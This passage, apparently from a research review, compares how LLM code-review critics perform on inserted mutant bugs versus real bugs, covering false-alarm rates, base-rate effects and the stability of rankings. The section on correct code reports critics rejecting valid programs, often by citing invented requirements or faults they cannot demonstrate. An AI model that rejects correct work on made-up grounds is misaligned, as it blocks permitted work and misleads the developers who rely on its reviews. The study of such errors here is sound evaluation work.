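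*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found later. The best critic, Claude Opus 5 run as an agent that could search the whole project, identified the known bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 percent overall.

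Much of the difference between the two benchmarks is due to newer models. GPT-5-mini, which was tested on both, found 34 percent of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 44 percent in CRBugBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 33 percent in CRBugBench, which is further evidence that its score of 0.066 was too low.

Yang and colleagues also tested critics on 800 changes from two large private code collections at one company, where detection fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. Only 23 percent of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the rest of the project or running the program. Critics also did worse on long changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file.

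A mutant in a short function poses few of these difficulties, because the change is small, the critic is given the faulty line and the task description usually contains everything else it needs. But real bugs aren't always harder to find than inserted ones, and in CriticGPT's evaluation the natural bugs were easier. The choice of real bugs can therefore change the gap between scores on mutants and on real bugs as much as the choice of operators can.

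### Correct code that critics reject

Neither benchmark measures false alarms. Each pull request has one known bug, so a comment about something else could be wrong or describe a bug that nobody recorded. To measure false alarms, researchers need code they have good reason to believe is correct.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five older models correct and faulty solutions to Python problems. Most of the faulty solutions contained inserted bugs. The table shows GPT-4o's errors on the MBPP problems under each of two prompts.

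| Prompt | Missed bugs | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| Verdict, then an explanation | 0.0% | 74.1% |

With the second prompt, which looks perfect when judged only on the faulty programs, GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of the correct programs. When the prompt also asked for a corrected program, GPT-4o rejected 87.9 percent of them.

Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for rejecting correct code. The stated reason was faulty logic in 48 percent of cases, often without an input on which the code would fail. In another 14 percent, it was an invented requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Mahmud found similar causes in the hardware study, where models misapplied Verilog's rules or rejected code for missing a timing requirement that was not in the specification.

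The newer models differed mainly in how often they rejected correct code. On Mahmud's full set of 114 pairs, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct modules. A test that contains only mutants cannot measure these false alarms because it includes no correct code.

A critic that rejects a lot of code will catch some bugs by accident. Mahmud had other models check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections, and a person reviewed every explanation the models called false. Overall, 94 percent of the explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty modules and correctly explained the bug in only 41 percent.

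A critic's error rates also depend on whether it gives its verdict before or after its reasoning. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, then the explanation. When Mahmud asked for the reasoning first, GPT-4.1's false alarm rate fell from 59 to 19 percent, while the share of bugs it missed rose from 2 to 9 percent. Asking for a longer explanation after the verdict did not help. A test set containing only mutants would have given the better, reasoning-first prompt a lower score, because it would have measured missed bugs but not false alarms.

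### When most code is correct

Test sets are often half faulty, but most code that reaches a reviewer may be fine. This changes how far a programmer can trust an alarm. If a share π of the code is faulty, and the critic rejects a share d of the faulty code and a share f of the correct code, then:

share of alarms that are right = π × d ÷ (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

In Mahmud's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 bugs but also rejected 15 of the 114 correct modules, or 13.2 percent. At these rates, if half of 1,000 modules were faulty, it would reject all 500 faulty modules and about 66 of the 500 correct ones, so 500 of the 566 modules it rejected, or 88 percent, would be faulty. If only 5 percent were faulty, it would reject all 50 faulty modules and about 125 of the 950 correct ones, so only 50 of the 175 modules it rejected, or 29 percent, would be faulty.

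The table repeats the calculation for two other models from the same test.

| Critic | Bugs missed | Correct code rejected | Alarms right, 50% faulty | Alarms right, 20% faulty | Alarms right, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 93% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 88% | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 63% | 29% | 8% |

Ranked by missed bugs alone, Claude Haiku 5.5 comes last of the three, although its alarms are the most reliable. If 5 percent of the code is faulty, a critic that catches every bug must reject no more than about 5.3 percent of correct code for at least half of its alarms to be right.

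These figures are uncertain because the test sets are small. With 114 correct modules, Gemini 3.8 Flash's true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 7.6 to 20.8 percent, so 20 to 41 percent of its alarms in the last column would be correct. When faults are rare, a precise estimate requires many more correct programs than faulty ones.

Finding code that is certainly correct is also difficult. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real pull requests, includes changes in which neither reviewers nor later fixes revealed a bug. It counts any comment on such a change as a false alarm, so a sensible suggestion about style counts against the critic as much as an imaginary bug does.

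### Do rankings carry over?

Scores on mutants could overstate every critic's ability and still show which critic is best. The table gives each model's results on the 42 designs that had both kinds of bug. Accuracy includes verdicts on the correct modules.

| Model | Accuracy, real bugs | Accuracy, mutants | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 98.8% | 1 | 0 |
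| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.4% | 97.6% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 95.2% | 98.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.2% | 95.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 94.0% | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 89.3% | 96.4% | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.1% | 88.1% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 85.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 83.3% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.4% | 75.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.8% | 81.0% | 9 | 4 |
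| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2% | 71.4% | 2 | 1 |

The two rankings by accuracy are almost the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Most of the errors were false alarms on the same correct modules, so these rankings had to be similar whatever the bugs were like. The correlation is only about 0.2 for rankings by missed bugs alone, and it disappears when Llama is excluded. This does not prove that mutants rank critics wrongly, because most models missed so few bugs that one more or one fewer would have changed their place.

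Kumar and colleagues' rankings are also unstable. Minimax M2.7 came second of five on the mutants and last on the real pull requests. But GPT-5.4 mini fell from third to last on the mutants alone between two runs of the experiment, with scores of 0.806 and 0.753, so differences of that size are too small to support a ranking.

Stronger evidence comes from older tools that locate faults by running a program's tests and listing the lines most likely to be responsible for a failure. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017), Pearson, Campos and colleagues checked ten published claims that one method was better than another. Seven of the claims held up on 2,995 mutants, but none held up on 310 real faults from the same programs. On the real faults, four comparisons came out the other way and six showed no significant difference.

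Metallaxis, the method that ranked first on mutants, ranked second to last on real faults. It mutates each line and checks how the test results change, which may give it an advantage when the fault is also a mutant, because the fault is then always on a line it can mutate. About 10 percent of the real faults involved a statement that it could not mutate, and about 30 percent of real fixes only added missing code. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) also found that one method was better on artificial faults and another on real ones.

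Security testing offers a more extreme case. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on programs with bugs that had mostly been inserted automatically. Together, the fuzzers found about 85 percent of the 978 bugs inserted in 16 of these programs, but none of the 50 publicly reported security bugs in three of the original programs. The inserted bugs tended to be close to code that the programs ran on almost any input.

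Fault locators and fuzzers run the program, so their results do not transfer directly to a critic that only reads it. Those results do show that even for tools that depend on a program's behavior, a ranking or a high score on inserted bugs may not hold on real ones.

### What a mutant score can still measure

Mutants are more useful for comparing two versions of one critic on the same programs. Suppose both versions review 1,000 mutants from different programs. The new version catches 60 that the old one misses, and the old one catches 30 that the new one misses. If the versions were equally good at finding mutants, their 90 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about 0.2 percent of the time. The comparison should also include correct programs.

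Such a comparison is least reliable when the new version has trained on mutants, since it may have learned only to recognize them. For instance, the direction that Ribeiro and colleagues derived from mutants did not carry over to real attempts at BigCodeBench problems. The comparison also fails when the mutants are too easy. Six of Mahmud's twelve models caught all 42 mutants, so this set could not be used to tell which of the six was better at finding bugs.

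Researchers can also use mutants to test a critic on one kind of fault at a time. In Kumar and colleagues' study, four of the five models found none of the labeled performance bugs, such as code that queries a database once for every item instead of once for all of them. An operator can produce many examples of one such mistake, while a collection of real bugs may contain only a few. A low score on this test is more informative than a high one, because a critic that misses the mistake in a five-line change will probably miss it in a long one, but a critic that catches it in five lines may still miss it among hundreds.

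Mutation tools can also make new test items, which no model has seen, whenever they are needed. Real bugs in public projects become less useful over time, because their fixes may enter the training data of later models. CRBugBench removes each project's later history and restricts internet access, but it cannot remove what a model has already learned. The programs being mutated must also be new, since a model may notice changes to programs it has memorized. Of Mahmud's 114 designs, 97 came from a public benchmark whose correct solutions may be in the models' training data. Mutants of recent private code would avoid this problem.
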